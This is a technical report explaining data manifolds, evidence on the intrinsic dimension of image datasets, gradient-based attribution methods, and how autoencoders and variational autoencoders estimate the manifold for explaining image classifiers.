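# Data manifolds learned by generative autoencoders as a basis for explaining image classifiers

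## What a data manifold is and what it means to explain a classifier

An image classifier is a function, now usually a neural network, that takes an image and returns a score for each class, such as each of the ten digits or each diagnosis in a set. The network has millions of weights learned from labelled examples, and a person can learn very little from them about why a particular image got a particular score. Explanation methods attempt to explain the score, usually by measuring how it changes when the image changes. However, most ways of changing an image produce unrealistic images. The set of realistic images, treated as a smooth geometric object, is called the data manifold. One family of methods estimates this manifold with a second network, often an autoencoder, which compresses images to a short code and rebuilds them from it. The network's outputs serve as the estimate, and these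 methods use only images from it in their explanations.

### Images as points

A greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 1,024 brightness values, say from 0 for black to 1 for white. If we treat these values as coordinates, the image is a point in a space of 1,024 dimensions. This space of all possible inputs is called the ambient space, and D stands for its dimension. For a colour image of the same size, D is 3,072, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value.

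Almost every point in the ambient space looks like television static. *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Loaiza-Ganem, Ross et al., 2024) proposes a thought experiment in which someone draws every pixel value at random, again and again, until a person accepts the result as a natural image. In practice, that never happens. Even if each pixel could only be black or white, there would be 2 to the power 1,024 possible images of this size, a number with 309 digits, and only a tiny fraction of them would be recognisable pictures.

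The set of natural images is also smooth, meaning that a slight deformation of one natural image gives another. A handwritten 3 is still a handwritten 3 if it leans a degree further or its stroke thickens a little. A manifold is a mathematical object with both properties. It takes up no volume in the space around it, and it has no breaks or corners when viewed up close.

### Tangent and normal directions

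A curve drawn on a sheet of paper is a simple example of a manifold. The sheet is the ambient space, with dimension D = 2 because it takes two numbers to locate a point on it. Locating a point on the curve takes only one number, the distance along the curve, so the curve has intrinsic dimension 1. At any point on the curve, a direction along it is called tangent, and a direction at right angles to it is called normal.

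On a circle of radius 1, the tangent direction at the point (cos t, sin t) is (−sin t, cos t), and the outward normal direction is (cos t, sin t). A straight step of length 0.1 in the tangent direction ends about 0.005 away from the circle, while the same step in the normal direction ends 0.1 away. Halving the step cuts the first distance to about a quarter and the second only to a half. So a tangent step moves off a curved manifold, but for small steps the distance from the manifold is negligible compared with the length of the step.

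The general definition uses d numbers instead of one. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, 2025) describes a d-dimensional manifold M in $\mathbb{R}^D$ as a smooth set in which d coordinates are enough to describe the neighbourhood of any point. Near each point x of M, there is a smooth, one-to-one map r from a region of $\mathbb{R}^d$ onto that neighbourhood, with a continuous inverse. Its $D \times d$ matrix of partial derivatives, J, must have rank d. The number d is the intrinsic dimension. A figure eight is not a manifold because no single coordinate can describe the neighbourhood of its crossing. A vector v is tangent to M at x if $v = Ja$ for some a in $\mathbb{R}^d$, and normal if $J^{\top}v = 0$. The tangent vectors form the tangent space, which has d dimensions, and the normal vectors form a space with the remaining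 D − d dimensions. Every vector in $\mathbb{R}^D$ splits in exactly one way into a tangent part and a normal part.

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) defines a tangent vector as the velocity of a curve that runs inside the manifold. A film of a digit slowly tilting is such a curve, and the rates at which its pixels brighten or darken at one frame form a tangent vector, with one entry per pixel. Brightening one pixel in an empty corner is, for a set of clean digits, close to a normal direction. For *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) generated 32 by 32 images of digits from ten numbers each, so they knew the manifold exactly. Each image has 1,024 pixels, with 10 independent tangent directions and 1,014 normal ones.

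The manifold hypothesis states that high-dimensional real-world data, including natural images, lie on or near a manifold whose intrinsic dimension d is much smaller than D. In the strict version, every possible image lies exactly on M, while in the looser version, most of the probability sits in a thin layer around M, which allows for effects such as sensor noise. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues note that the hypothesis can be loosened further by letting the dimension vary from place to place. The next section covers the evidence on how well real image collections fit any of these versions.

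### The classifier and its gradient

A classifier with K classes is a function $f: \mathbb{R}^D \to \mathbb{R}^K$ that takes a point x of the ambient space and returns K scores. The score for class c is $f_c(x)$, and the predicted class is the one with the highest score. By convention, these are the raw scores, before softmax converts them into probabilities that add up to 1. The raw score avoids an ambiguity in the probability, which can rise merely because the scores of other classes have fallen. The domain of f is the whole ambient space, so the network returns K scores for static just as it does for a photograph, although nobody trained it on static.

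The input gradient is the list of partial derivatives of one class score with respect to each pixel:

$$\nabla f_c(x) = \left(\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial x_1}, \ldots, \frac{\partial f_c}{\partial x_D}\right)$$

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) motivates the use of the input gradient as an explanation with a linear classifier, $f_c(x) = w^{\top}x + b$. The size of each weight in $w$ shows how much the corresponding pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near a given image, and the weights of that approximation are the input gradient. Large entries in the gradient mark the pixels where a small change moves the score most. One backward pass through the network computes all $D$ entries.

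An attribution is an explanation of this form: one number per input feature, which people usually view as a heat map over the image. The plain gradient is the first of four attributions that recur in the chapters below. The second, Input × Gradient, multiplies each entry by the pixel's own value:

$$A_i(x) = x_i \, \frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

In *Not Just A Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) interpret this as a first-order estimate of how much the score would fall if the input were set to zero. For a linear classifier, it gives each pixel's exact contribution. It also assigns zero to every pixel whose value is zero. If zero represents black, a black ball on a white background is therefore never highlighted on the map, however much the classifier depends on it.

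SmoothGrad is a response to noise in the gradient. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, followed the partial derivatives of one pixel along a very short line between two images that looked identical to a person, and found that they swung sharply. A single gradient might then reflect meaningless local wobble in the function. They proposed an average over n copies of the image with random noise added:

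$$A(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \nabla f_c(x + \varepsilon_j), \qquad \varepsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the brightness range gave the clearest maps, and using more than 50 copies changed them little further. The paper left open whether the clearer map is also more accurate, since the scattered pixels in the raw gradient could be what the network actually uses.

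Integrated Gradients deals with a different defect. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, and so is Input × Gradient, although x is the only thing the output depends on. Their remedy is to choose a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of any content (for images, usually all black), and to add up gradients along the straight path from the baseline to the input:

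$$A_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_c\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the change in the output. In general, the attributions add up to $f_c(x) - f_c(x')$. The baseline still has to be chosen. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list the average image, a random training image and a blurred copy as alternatives to black, and argue that an attribution means something only relative to the chosen baseline.

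For the manifold question, the most important difference between these methods is where they take gradients. The plain gradient and Input × Gradient take them only at the image itself. SmoothGrad takes them at noisy copies of the image, and Integrated Gradients with a black baseline takes them at a series of dimmed copies, most of them darker than anything in an ordinary photo collection.

A counterfactual is a changed version of an input that the classifier assigns to a different, chosen class. An example is an image of a 3 with its left side closed enough that the classifier gives 8 the highest score.

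### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes how the classifier behaves, and plausible if it looks right to a person. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, show how much the two can differ. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and, in one version, added a coloured square in the corner that indicated the class in up to 95 per cent of the images. Networks with ordinary training did better on the square alone than on the garment alone. An attribution map that highlights the corner for such a network is faithful, even though it looks wrong to a person.

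The researchers then trained networks with an extra penalty on attributions that fell outside the garment. Averaged over their settings, which also included telltale backgrounds and colour casts, the share of attribution on the garment rose by up to 14 percentage points, while accuracy improved by at most 1.6. The penalty changed the maps more than the networks' behaviour, so a person looking at such a map would think the network relies on the shirt when the corner square still drives part of its decision. Training on images with everything except the garment blanked out improved accuracy more, by up to 4.8 points, but improved the maps less.

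A map can also mislead by reflecting the image regardless of what the network has learned. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on photographs of cats and dogs. In one training set a translucent watermark appeared on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats, in a second on half of each, and in a third on none. The first group of networks clearly used the watermark, because their ranking score (1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing) fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when it was no longer associated with the class. Yet five attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients, highlighted the watermark about equally for all three groups, so the maps could not be used to tell which networks had learned to rely on it. The maps also resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which involves no classifier. Highlighting the watermark was not simply an error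 even for the networks trained without it, because their score also fell slightly, from 0.90 to 0.87, when it appeared.

An explanation can be faithful without being useful. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) proved in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* that if we know only that a function is differentiable, learning its exact gradient at one point does not reduce the complexity of the set of functions it could be. The function could still take any value a short distance away. The gradient becomes informative once there is a bound on how steep the function is and how fast its slope changes.

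### The argument for staying on the manifold

The case for using a data manifold in explanations runs in four steps, which the rest of the report tests one by one.

1. Real images occupy a thin set in the ambient space, with d far smaller than D.
2. Training constrains the classifier only on that set, because every training image comes from it. Two classifiers that agree everywhere on the manifold have the same training error and the same test error, whatever they do elsewhere.
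3. Many explanations depend on what the classifier does elsewhere. The gradient has a component in every normal direction, and with 10 tangent directions against 1,014 normal ones, the normal part can easily dominate. Noisy copies, dimmed copies and images with a patch blacked out can all lie off the manifold.
4. Explanations should therefore be confined to the manifold. For an attribution, this means keeping the tangent part and discarding the rest, an operation known as tangent projection. For a path, a removed feature or a counterfactual, it means passing only through realistic images.

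Anders and colleagues reached the fourth step because they were worried about deception. A bank could reject loan applicants because of their gender and still present attributions that point to income, by altering its classifier only where there are no real applicants. Bordt and colleagues reached it because they were concerned with human understanding. They argue that a normal direction leads to images that no one would recognise, so a person can make little sense of an attribution that points that way. The first argument is about faithfulness and the second is closer to plausibility, and a method could achieve one without the other.

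## Whether natural images lie near a low-dimensional manifold

The case for confining explanations to the data manifold starts from the claim that realistic images can vary in only a few independent directions. Two observations support this claim, that every realistic image has realistic neighbours and that random pixels almost never form a picture. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) traces both to a 2016 textbook by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues. It adds that neural networks learn to classify images from a few hundred or a few thousand examples per class, even though the number of examples a learner needs can grow exponentially with the dimension of the data. Learning from so few examples would be surprising if images varied in thousands of independent ways.

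These observations don't settle whether natural images lie near a low-dimensional manifold. Random pixels fail to produce realistic images, which shows that realistic images take up a tiny share of the ambient space, but a set with a tiny volume can still have a high dimension. If every pixel of a 32 by 32 image were restricted to the darker half of its range, the possible images would fill only one part in 2 to the power 1,024 of the space and still vary in all 1,024 dimensions. The realistic neighbours show that there are at least a few tangent directions, but they don't put an upper limit on the number. Fast learning could also have other causes, such as classes that lie far apart.

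### The formal test

Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan (2013), in *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis*, turned the hypothesis into a statement that data can refute. This takes some care, because without further limits the hypothesis is always true. A single curve can wind through a cube so densely that it passes within any chosen distance of every point, so it "fits" any data at all. To rule this out, the test fixes four quantities in advance:

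- The dimension d of the manifold.
- An upper limit V on its volume, which means length for a curve and area for a surface.
- A lower limit τ on its reach. The reach is the largest distance such that every point closer to the manifold than that has a single nearest point on it. A circle of radius 1 has reach 1, because its centre is equally far from every point on the circle. A curve with two strands running 0.2 apart has a reach of at most 0.1, and sharp bends also make the reach small.
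- An error ε, the mean squared distance from the data to the manifold that the user is willing to accept.

For a manifold M and data with probability distribution P, the mean squared distance is

$$L(M, P) = \int d(x, M)^2 \, dP(x)$$

where d(x, M) is the distance from x to the nearest point of M. The algorithm takes random samples of the data, scaled to fit in a ball of radius 1, and returns one of two verdicts:

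1. Some d-dimensional manifold with volume at most CV and reach at least τ/C has a mean squared distance of at most Cε.
2. No d-dimensional manifold with volume at most V/C and reach at least Cτ has a mean squared distance of at most ε/C.

Here C is a constant that depends only on d. The verdict is correct with probability at least 1 − δ, where the user chooses δ. At least one of the statements is always true, and both are true in borderline cases, where either verdict counts as correct. A positive verdict means only that the data lie near a manifold of the chosen kind, since the test allows for some error.

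The number of samples required is of the order of

$$n = \varepsilon^{-2}\big[N_p \ln^4(N_p/\varepsilon) + \ln(1/\delta)\big], \qquad N_p = V\tau^{-d} + V(\varepsilon\tau)^{-d/2}$$

The required number of samples n does not depend on the ambient dimension D, so images with a million pixels need no more samples than images with a thousand if d, V and τ are the same. But n depends exponentially on d. With d = 10, V = 1, τ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, N_p is about 10^15 and n is about 10^25, ignoring constant factors. For comparison, MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 70,000 images.

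The computing time is worse. The algorithm tries a huge number of arrangements of small cylinders that could surround a manifold, fits a smooth piece of surface inside each cylinder, and joins the pieces. Nobody can run such a test on photographs, because the number of operations is exponential in $(V/\tau^d)\, n \ln(1/\tau)$, which in this example is above 10^35.

Even with unlimited computing power, a user would have to choose V and τ, and nobody knows sensible values for photographs. Koulakis and Seibold (2026), in *The Data Manifold under the Microscope*, point out that many theoretical guarantees about manifolds depend on such constants, which no one can check on realistic data. They built image collections for which these constants can be measured. One shows simple shapes (a square, an ellipse and a heart) at every combination of size, rotation and position on a fine grid, with d =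 4 and D = 4,096. Differences between neighbouring images on the grid give the tangent directions, volume and reach, but ordinary photographs have no such grid.

The limit on volume also matters. In *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis*, Kiani, Wang and Weber (2024) constructed one-dimensional curves with a bounded reach but no bound on length, which wind past exponentially many corners of a high-dimensional cube. They proved that a broad class of learning algorithms, including standard gradient-based training, needs an exponential number of steps to learn certain small networks from data on these curves. Low dimension alone therefore does not explain why image classification is learnable.

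A practical substitute for the formal test exists, but it was demonstrated on data very unlike photographs. Medina, Ness and colleagues (2018), in *Heuristic Framework for Multi-Scale Testing of the Multi-Manifold Hypothesis*, group data points by their local dimension, fit flat pieces to each group, and measure how far held-out points fall from those pieces. They tried the method on a sphere with a line through it and on a laser scan of the Golden Gate Bridge, both of which have an ambient dimension of 3.

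The best-known example of a specific manifold in natural images comes from patches of 3 by 3 pixels. Fefferman and colleagues cite an earlier study of many such patches, which found that, as points in nine-dimensional space, they lie approximately on a Klein bottle, a closed two-dimensional surface with no inside or outside. This is evidence of curved, low-dimensional structure, but it gives little idea of the dimension of a whole image. A 30 by 30 image contains 100 non-overlapping patches, and if each varied independently in two dimensions, the total would be 200. The actual total depends on how strongly distant patches constrain each other, which no study of single patches can measure.

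### Estimating the dimension from distances

Most empirical studies assume that a manifold exists and estimate its dimension, d. The usual method relies on how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. If data points are spread evenly along a curve, doubling the radius of a ball around one of them doubles the number of points inside. On a surface, the number quadruples, and on a d-dimensional manifold it grows by a factor of 2^d. When d is large, most points in a ball are therefore near its edge, and a data point's nearest neighbours are all at almost the same distance from it.

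The statisticians Elizaveta Levina and Peter Bickel turned this into a formula. Let $r_j$ be the distance from an image to its j-th nearest neighbour in the dataset. With k neighbours, the estimated dimension at that image is

$$\hat{d} = \frac{k-1}{\ln(r_k/r_1) + \ln(r_k/r_2) + \cdots + \ln(r_k/r_{k-1})}$$

The formula works because, for points spread evenly in a d-dimensional ball of radius R, the share within distance r of the centre is $(r/R)^d$. The average of ln(R/r) over the points' distances r is then 1/d. The formula computes this average from the data and takes its reciprocal to estimate d.

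Suppose an image has five neighbours at distances 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. The natural logarithms of 1/0.5, 1/0.7, 1/0.8 and 1/0.9 are 0.693, 0.357, 0.223 and 0.105. Their average is 0.345, so the estimated dimension is 1/0.345, or about 2.9. If the neighbours had been at 0.90, 0.93, 0.96, 0.98 and 1.0, the estimate would have been about 17. One image gives a very rough estimate, so researchers combine thousands. Pope and colleagues average the logarithms over all images, then invert the result.

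They applied this to seven standard datasets, with these results:

| Dataset | Content | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 7 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| SVHN | house numbers | 9 | 14 | 18 | 19 |
| CIFAR-100 | small photographs, 100 classes | 11 | 18 | 22 | 23 |
| CelebA | faces of celebrities | 9 | 17 | 24 | 26 |
| CIFAR-10 | small photographs, 10 classes | 13 | 21 | 25 | 26 |
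| MS-COCO | everyday scenes | 22 | 33 | 37 | 36 |
| ImageNet | photographs of objects and animals | 26 | 38 | 43 | 43 |

An ImageNet picture at the usual size has 150,528 pixel values, so an estimated dimension of 26 to 43 is thousands of times smaller. The order of the datasets is also plausible, with digits lowest and varied photographs highest. But the exact values depend a good deal on k. The estimate for CelebA almost triples between k = 3 and k = 20.

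Nobody knows the true dimension of ImageNet, so Pope and colleagues tested the estimator on images generated by BigGAN, a network that turns a list of 128 random numbers into a picture. They generated images of basenjis, a breed of dog, with all but 10 of the numbers held at zero. The set of images could then have at most 10 dimensions, and the estimates settled around 10 as the number of images grew. This is good evidence that the method works on complicated images when the dimension is about 10. However, the true dimension could be lower than 10, because some inputs may not affect the image, and the test does not guarantee that the method works when the dimension is 40.

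A further experiment supports the idea that intrinsic dimension is a real property of image data. Pope and colleagues trained classifiers to tell generated basenjis from generated beagles. When the image generator had more free inputs, the classifiers needed more training images to reach the same error. Enlarging the images from 16 to 256 pixels a side, which multiplies D by 256, made almost no difference to the number of training images needed.

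### How far the estimators disagree

Many other estimators exist, and their results on real images can differ widely. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux compared eight of them. One test set consisted of 698 pictures of a sculpted face that vary only in two coordinates for the camera position and one for the lighting, so the true dimension should be 3. The lowest estimate was 3.49, from TwoNN, which uses only the ratio between the distances to the two nearest neighbours. The Levina–Bickel estimator gave 4.34. Local PCA, which counts the directions in which an image's neighbours spread out noticeably, gave 10.05, and CA-PCA, a version that corrects for curvature, gave 25.71.

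For 6,742 MNIST images of the digit 1, the estimates ran from 7.92 to 84.66, with most between 8 and 13. CA-PCA again gave the highest estimate, although it had been one of the best methods on artificial manifolds, where it was often almost exactly right. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux suggest that in spaces with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, many small but non-zero spreads add up and cause errors in the methods that count directions.

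Estimates for the faces can be checked against the number 3, which comes from how the pictures were made. For the digits, the accepted range of 8 to 11 is itself an estimate, so agreement with it may only mean that similar methods share the same errors. The cluster of estimates between 8 and 13 is therefore weak evidence that CA-PCA, the outlier, is wrong about the digits.

Estimators of intrinsic dimension can underestimate the true value. On a 20-dimensional sphere with 2,000 evenly spread points and no noise, the Levina–Bickel estimator gave 15.1 and TwoNN gave 16.7. Both estimates were low because 2,000 points are far too few to cover neighbourhoods on a curved, high-dimensional surface. If the same bias affects photographs, the estimates of 26 to 43 for ImageNet are too low.

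### Estimates from diffusion models

A diffusion model, a generative network that learns to remove noise from images, offers another way to estimate the manifold's dimension, d. This method does not depend on how many real images lie near a given one. Kiani and colleagues repeatedly added small amounts of noise to an image and collected the model's corrections, which point back towards the manifold and so are normal to it. The number of independent directions among these corrections is D − d, and subtracting it from D gives d.

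These estimates of intrinsic dimension were much higher than those from neighbour distances. For MNIST, they ranged from 66 for the digit 1 to 120 for the digit 2. For KMNIST, which contains handwritten Japanese characters, they ranged from 128 to 205. For Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing, they ranged from 125 for sneakers to 596 for pullovers. All these images have 784 pixels, so an intrinsic dimension of 596 is not low.

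Part of the gap between the estimates probably comes from the scale at which they are measured. The nearest neighbour of a handwritten 1 in MNIST was drawn separately and differs from it in many pixels, so neighbour distances can only capture coarse variation. A diffusion model can be probed at much smaller distances, where slight changes in grey levels along a stroke may count as separate directions. The choice of scale matters in practice for explanation methods, because the published evidence on MNIST is consistent with a tangent projection onto anywhere from about ten directions to over a hundred.

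Another method works with large photographs. Suppose we add random noise of size σ to every pixel of images that lie on a d-dimensional manifold. The noise spreads the data over the D − d directions normal to the manifold, so doubling σ divides the probability density at a point on the manifold by about 2 to the power D − d. We can therefore calculate d from the rate at which the density falls as σ grows. *A Geometric View of Data Complexity* (2024) introduced FLIPD, which uses a trained diffusion model to calculate this rate and estimate a separate dimension for each image. The paper applied FLIPD to 1,600 images from LAION, a collection gathered from the web, using the image generator Stable Diffusion. Blank images and placeholder icons had some of the lowest estimates, as expected.

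Leung, Hosseinzadeh and Loaiza-Ganem (2025), in *On Convolutions, Intrinsic Dimension, and Diffusion Models*, later proved that FLIPD is correct under realistic assumptions. In practice, a trained network only approximates the density, and the estimate depends on the noise level. *A Connection Between Score Matching and Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) compared FLIPD with an estimate based on the model's denoising error, using 500 photographs of 512 by 512 pixels. The two estimates were highly correlated, so they ranked the images similarly by complexity. But FLIPD usually gave higher values at low noise levels, and with Stable Diffusion 2 it gave negative dimensions at high noise levels. For large photographs, the estimates are therefore more reliable for ranking images by complexity than for measuring their dimension.

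Image generation also provides indirect evidence. *One-step Latent-free Image Generation with Pixel Mean Flows* (2026) compared networks that predict a clean image with networks that predict a quantity containing noise. Both approaches worked for 64 by 64 images processed in patches of 48 values. For 256 by 256 images in patches of 768 values, predicting clean images still worked, but the other approach failed completely. The paper's explanation is that clean images lie on a low-dimensional manifold, whereas noise fills the whole space and overwhelms a network of limited width. The result supports the view that image patches are highly compressible, but it doesn't show whether they lie on a curved manifold, in a flat, low-dimensional subspace, or in a set with no smooth structure.

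### One connected piece

Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022) argue in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* that images in common datasets lie on separate manifolds, one for each class, rather than on the single connected surface assumed by the simplest form of the manifold hypothesis. For example, a person could gradually reshape any handwritten 2 into any other 2 and have a 2 at every stage, but reshaping a 2 into an 8 would probably produce some images that are neither.

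Brown and colleagues tested whether image data lie in separate pieces by using a limitation of generative models. A continuous network whose inputs come from one connected region can only produce a connected set of outputs, so if the data are in separate pieces, some of its outputs must fall in the gaps between them. They trained one Wasserstein autoencoder, a type of autoencoder that can generate new images, on a whole dataset, and compared it with a set of autoencoders trained on one class each, using the same total compute. As a control, they also split the data at random. They scored the generated images by FID, which measures how far their statistics are from those of real images, so lower is better.

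On MNIST, the single model scored 19.1, the random split 23.7 and the split by class 13.5, where lower is better. The order was the same on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. On SVHN, the random split did better than the split by class. On CIFAR-100, the split by class did much worse than the single model (209.9 against 145.0), which the researchers attributed to having too few images per class. The evidence that splitting by class helps is therefore clear for three of the five datasets. Even on those three, separate models might do better because one class is easier to learn than ten.

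If classes are separate, every continuous path from a 3 to an 8 must leave the manifold, which is a difficulty for counterfactual explanations. The separation does not affect tangent directions, because they depend only on the immediate neighbourhood of an image.

### One dimension throughout

A single manifold has the same dimension everywhere, but it seems unlikely that images of a 1 and images of an 8 vary in the same number of ways. Brown and colleagues applied the Levina–Bickel estimator to each class separately in six datasets. The estimates differed widely between classes in every dataset except SVHN, and the differences persisted when they changed k or used subsets of the images. Kiani and colleagues' estimates from diffusion models differ even more between classes, by a factor of nearly five for Fashion-MNIST.

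The two methods give different estimates of the dimension, but both indicate that it varies. This is why Brown and colleagues propose the union of manifolds hypothesis, which holds that the data lie on several separate manifolds that may have different dimensions. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a book on the theory of learned representations, adopts a mixture of manifolds as its general assumption. An explanation method that uses the same number of tangent directions for every image will therefore use too many for some images and too few for others.

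### Smoothness

Tangent directions exist only where the manifold is smooth, and sharp edges in an image can make it non-smooth. Suppose a black shape with a straight vertical edge moves to the right across a white background, and each pixel records the share of its area that is black. While the edge crosses one column of pixels, only that column darkens. When the edge reaches the next column, the first column stops changing and the next one begins to darken. In the ambient space, the image moves in a straight line and then turns through a right angle. The path has a corner each time the edge enters a new column, and it has no single tangent direction there.

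Real lenses blur edges over several pixels, which rounds off the corners in the path, but the path still changes direction completely within a shift of a few pixels. A tangent direction therefore predicts the effect of a shift well only if the shift is very small. Smoothness also fails where manifolds of different dimensions meet. In the example of the sphere and the line, Medina and colleagues' method assigned 37 points a dimension of 3, although the line has dimension 1 and the sphere has dimension 2.

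### Thickness from sensor noise

Sensor noise perturbs a photograph in all D directions, which gives the data some thickness. Similarly, a sheet of paper is effectively two-dimensional when measured in centimetres but three-dimensional when measured in hundredths of a millimetre.

Rueff, Ghezal and colleagues (2026), in *3L-D*, directly measured how noise raises the estimated dimension of images. They filmed scale models of landscapes under six levels of light, from a bright reference level down to a cloudy, moonless night. A motorised platform repeated the same movement each time, so the six versions of every frame matched pixel for pixel. At the reference level, the estimated dimension was between 2 and 3, which is low because the frames come from continuous video. It stayed the same under a full moon, but rose to about 7 at the next level, 20 at the one after that, and 31 to 36 in the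 darkest scenes. Noise accounts for the whole increase, because the content had not changed.

Collecting more images does not stop noise from inflating the estimated dimension. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux added noise to points on a five-dimensional sphere in a ten-dimensional space. The TwoNN estimator gave a dimension of 4.97 without noise, 6.99 with 500 noisy points and 7.77 with 2,000. With more points, nearest neighbours are closer together, so noise makes up more of the difference between them. Estimates from larger neighbourhoods are less sensitive to noise, but those neighbourhoods include more of the manifold's curvature.

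Theoretical work often ignores thickness. *Polynomial Denoisers on the Image Manifold* (2026) proves its results for images exactly on a manifold, and notes that real images behave the same way only at noise levels well above their thickness. For explanations, the distinction between tangent and normal directions likewise becomes meaningful only for changes larger than the sensor noise, because smaller changes are realistic in any direction.

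### Adequate sampling

Neighbour-based estimators assume that the data points around each image are close together and evenly spread, but photographs satisfy neither condition. On a d-dimensional manifold, halving the typical distance between neighbours takes 2^d times as many images, or about a trillion times as many for d = 40. Uneven sampling can cause even larger errors. When Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux drew 2,000 points unevenly from the 20-dimensional sphere, the Levina–Bickel estimate fell from 15.1 to 5.7, and the TwoNN estimate from 16.7 to 6.4. People photograph some things far more often than others, so a low estimate for a photo collection may partly reflect what they chose to photograph.

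The shortage of samples makes it hard to learn the manifold itself, as well as to estimate its dimension. Koulakis and Seibold cite a 2012 theorem by Genovese and colleagues on the largest distance between a true manifold of dimension d and an estimate of it from n samples. For the best possible method in the worst case, this distance shrinks roughly in proportion to $n^{-2/(2+d)}$. Halving the error takes 8 times as many images if d = 4, but about two million times as many if d = 40. Unless natural images are much easier than the worst case, a network trained on ImageNet will learn a manifold that differs from the true one in at least some places.

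## How autoencoders and diffusion models learn the manifold

Nobody can write down a formula for the manifold of natural images, so explanation methods use a network that approximates it from examples. A manifold is defined using a smooth map from d coordinates to the neighbourhood of a point. An autoencoder learns such a map, called the decoder, and a second map, the encoder, that finds the coordinates of a given image. A diffusion model instead learns to make a noisy image look realistic again, without using coordinates.

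### The autoencoder

An autoencoder processes an image in four steps:

1. The input x is a list of D pixel values.
2. The encoder e, a neural network, turns x into a code z = e(x), a list of m numbers, where m is usually much smaller than D.
3. The decoder g, a second network, turns the code into a reconstruction g(z), which again has D pixel values.
4. The loss measures how far the reconstruction is from the input, usually as a squared distance.

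Training adjusts both networks together to minimise the average loss over the training images:

$$\min_{e,\,g} \; \mathbb{E}_x \, \lVert x - g(e(x)) \rVert^2$$

This requires no class labels. The space of codes is called the latent space, and its dimension is m. The designer chooses m, so it can differ from the intrinsic dimension d, which is a property of the data.

Suppose images have only two pixels and the second is always twice as bright as the first. All the data then lie on the line (t, 2t). The encoder e(x) = (x₁ + 2x₂)/5 and the decoder g(z) = (z, 2z) reconstruct such images perfectly. For example, the image (0.3, 0.6) has the code 0.3, which decodes to (0.3, 0.6). The image (0.5, 0) is not on the line. Its code is 0.1, which decodes to (0.1, 0.2), the nearest point on the line.

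An autoencoder with only linear layers can fit only a straight line or a plane. Martino, Moroni and Martinelli (2023) note in *Are We Using Autoencoders in a Wrong Way?* that such an autoencoder is closely related to principal component analysis (PCA), the standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most. An autoencoder with non-linear layers can fit a curved manifold.

The code has to be short because if m were equal to D, both networks could copy their input and reach zero loss without learning anything about images. A short code has room only for the variations that the decoder needs to reconstruct the training images. But training does nothing to prevent the codes of real images from forming scattered clumps. The decoder is not trained on codes from the gaps between these clumps, so a code picked at random will often produce an unrealistic image.

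### The variational autoencoder

Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced a version that closes these gaps by making the code random. For each latent dimension i, the encoder of a variational autoencoder (VAE) outputs a mean μᵢ and a standard deviation σᵢ. The code is then

$$z_i = \mu_i + \sigma_i \varepsilon_i, \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1)$$

The random number εᵢ comes from outside the network, so z is a differentiable function of μᵢ and σᵢ, and the network can be trained with ordinary gradient methods. With batches of 100 images, one random draw per image was enough.

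Training maximises an objective with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x) \,\Vert\, p(z)\big)$$

Here q(z|x) is the distribution of codes that the encoder assigns to the image x, and p(x|z) is the probability density that the decoder assigns to x given the code z. The prior p(z) is a fixed distribution, usually with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every latent dimension.

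The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. If the decoder treats each pixel as normally distributed around its output with variance γ, this term equals −‖x − g(z)‖²/(2γ), averaged over the random codes, plus a number that does not depend on the image. The second term is a penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another, and in this case it is

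$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \left(\mu_i^2 + \sigma_i^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma_i^2\right)$$

A latent dimension with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 has a KL penalty of 0 but carries no information about the image. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.1 makes the code more precise and raises the penalty to 1.8. Moving the mean to 2 as well raises it to 3.8.

The first term alone would shrink the standard deviations towards zero, giving a plain autoencoder, while the second alone would give every image the same distribution of codes. Together they give each image a small cloud of codes not far from the origin. Neighbouring clouds overlap, and a code in the overlap has to decode to something close to both images, so the decoder's output changes gradually across the latent space. The clouds of all the training images together roughly fill the prior distribution, so drawing m numbers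 from the prior and decoding them produces a new image.

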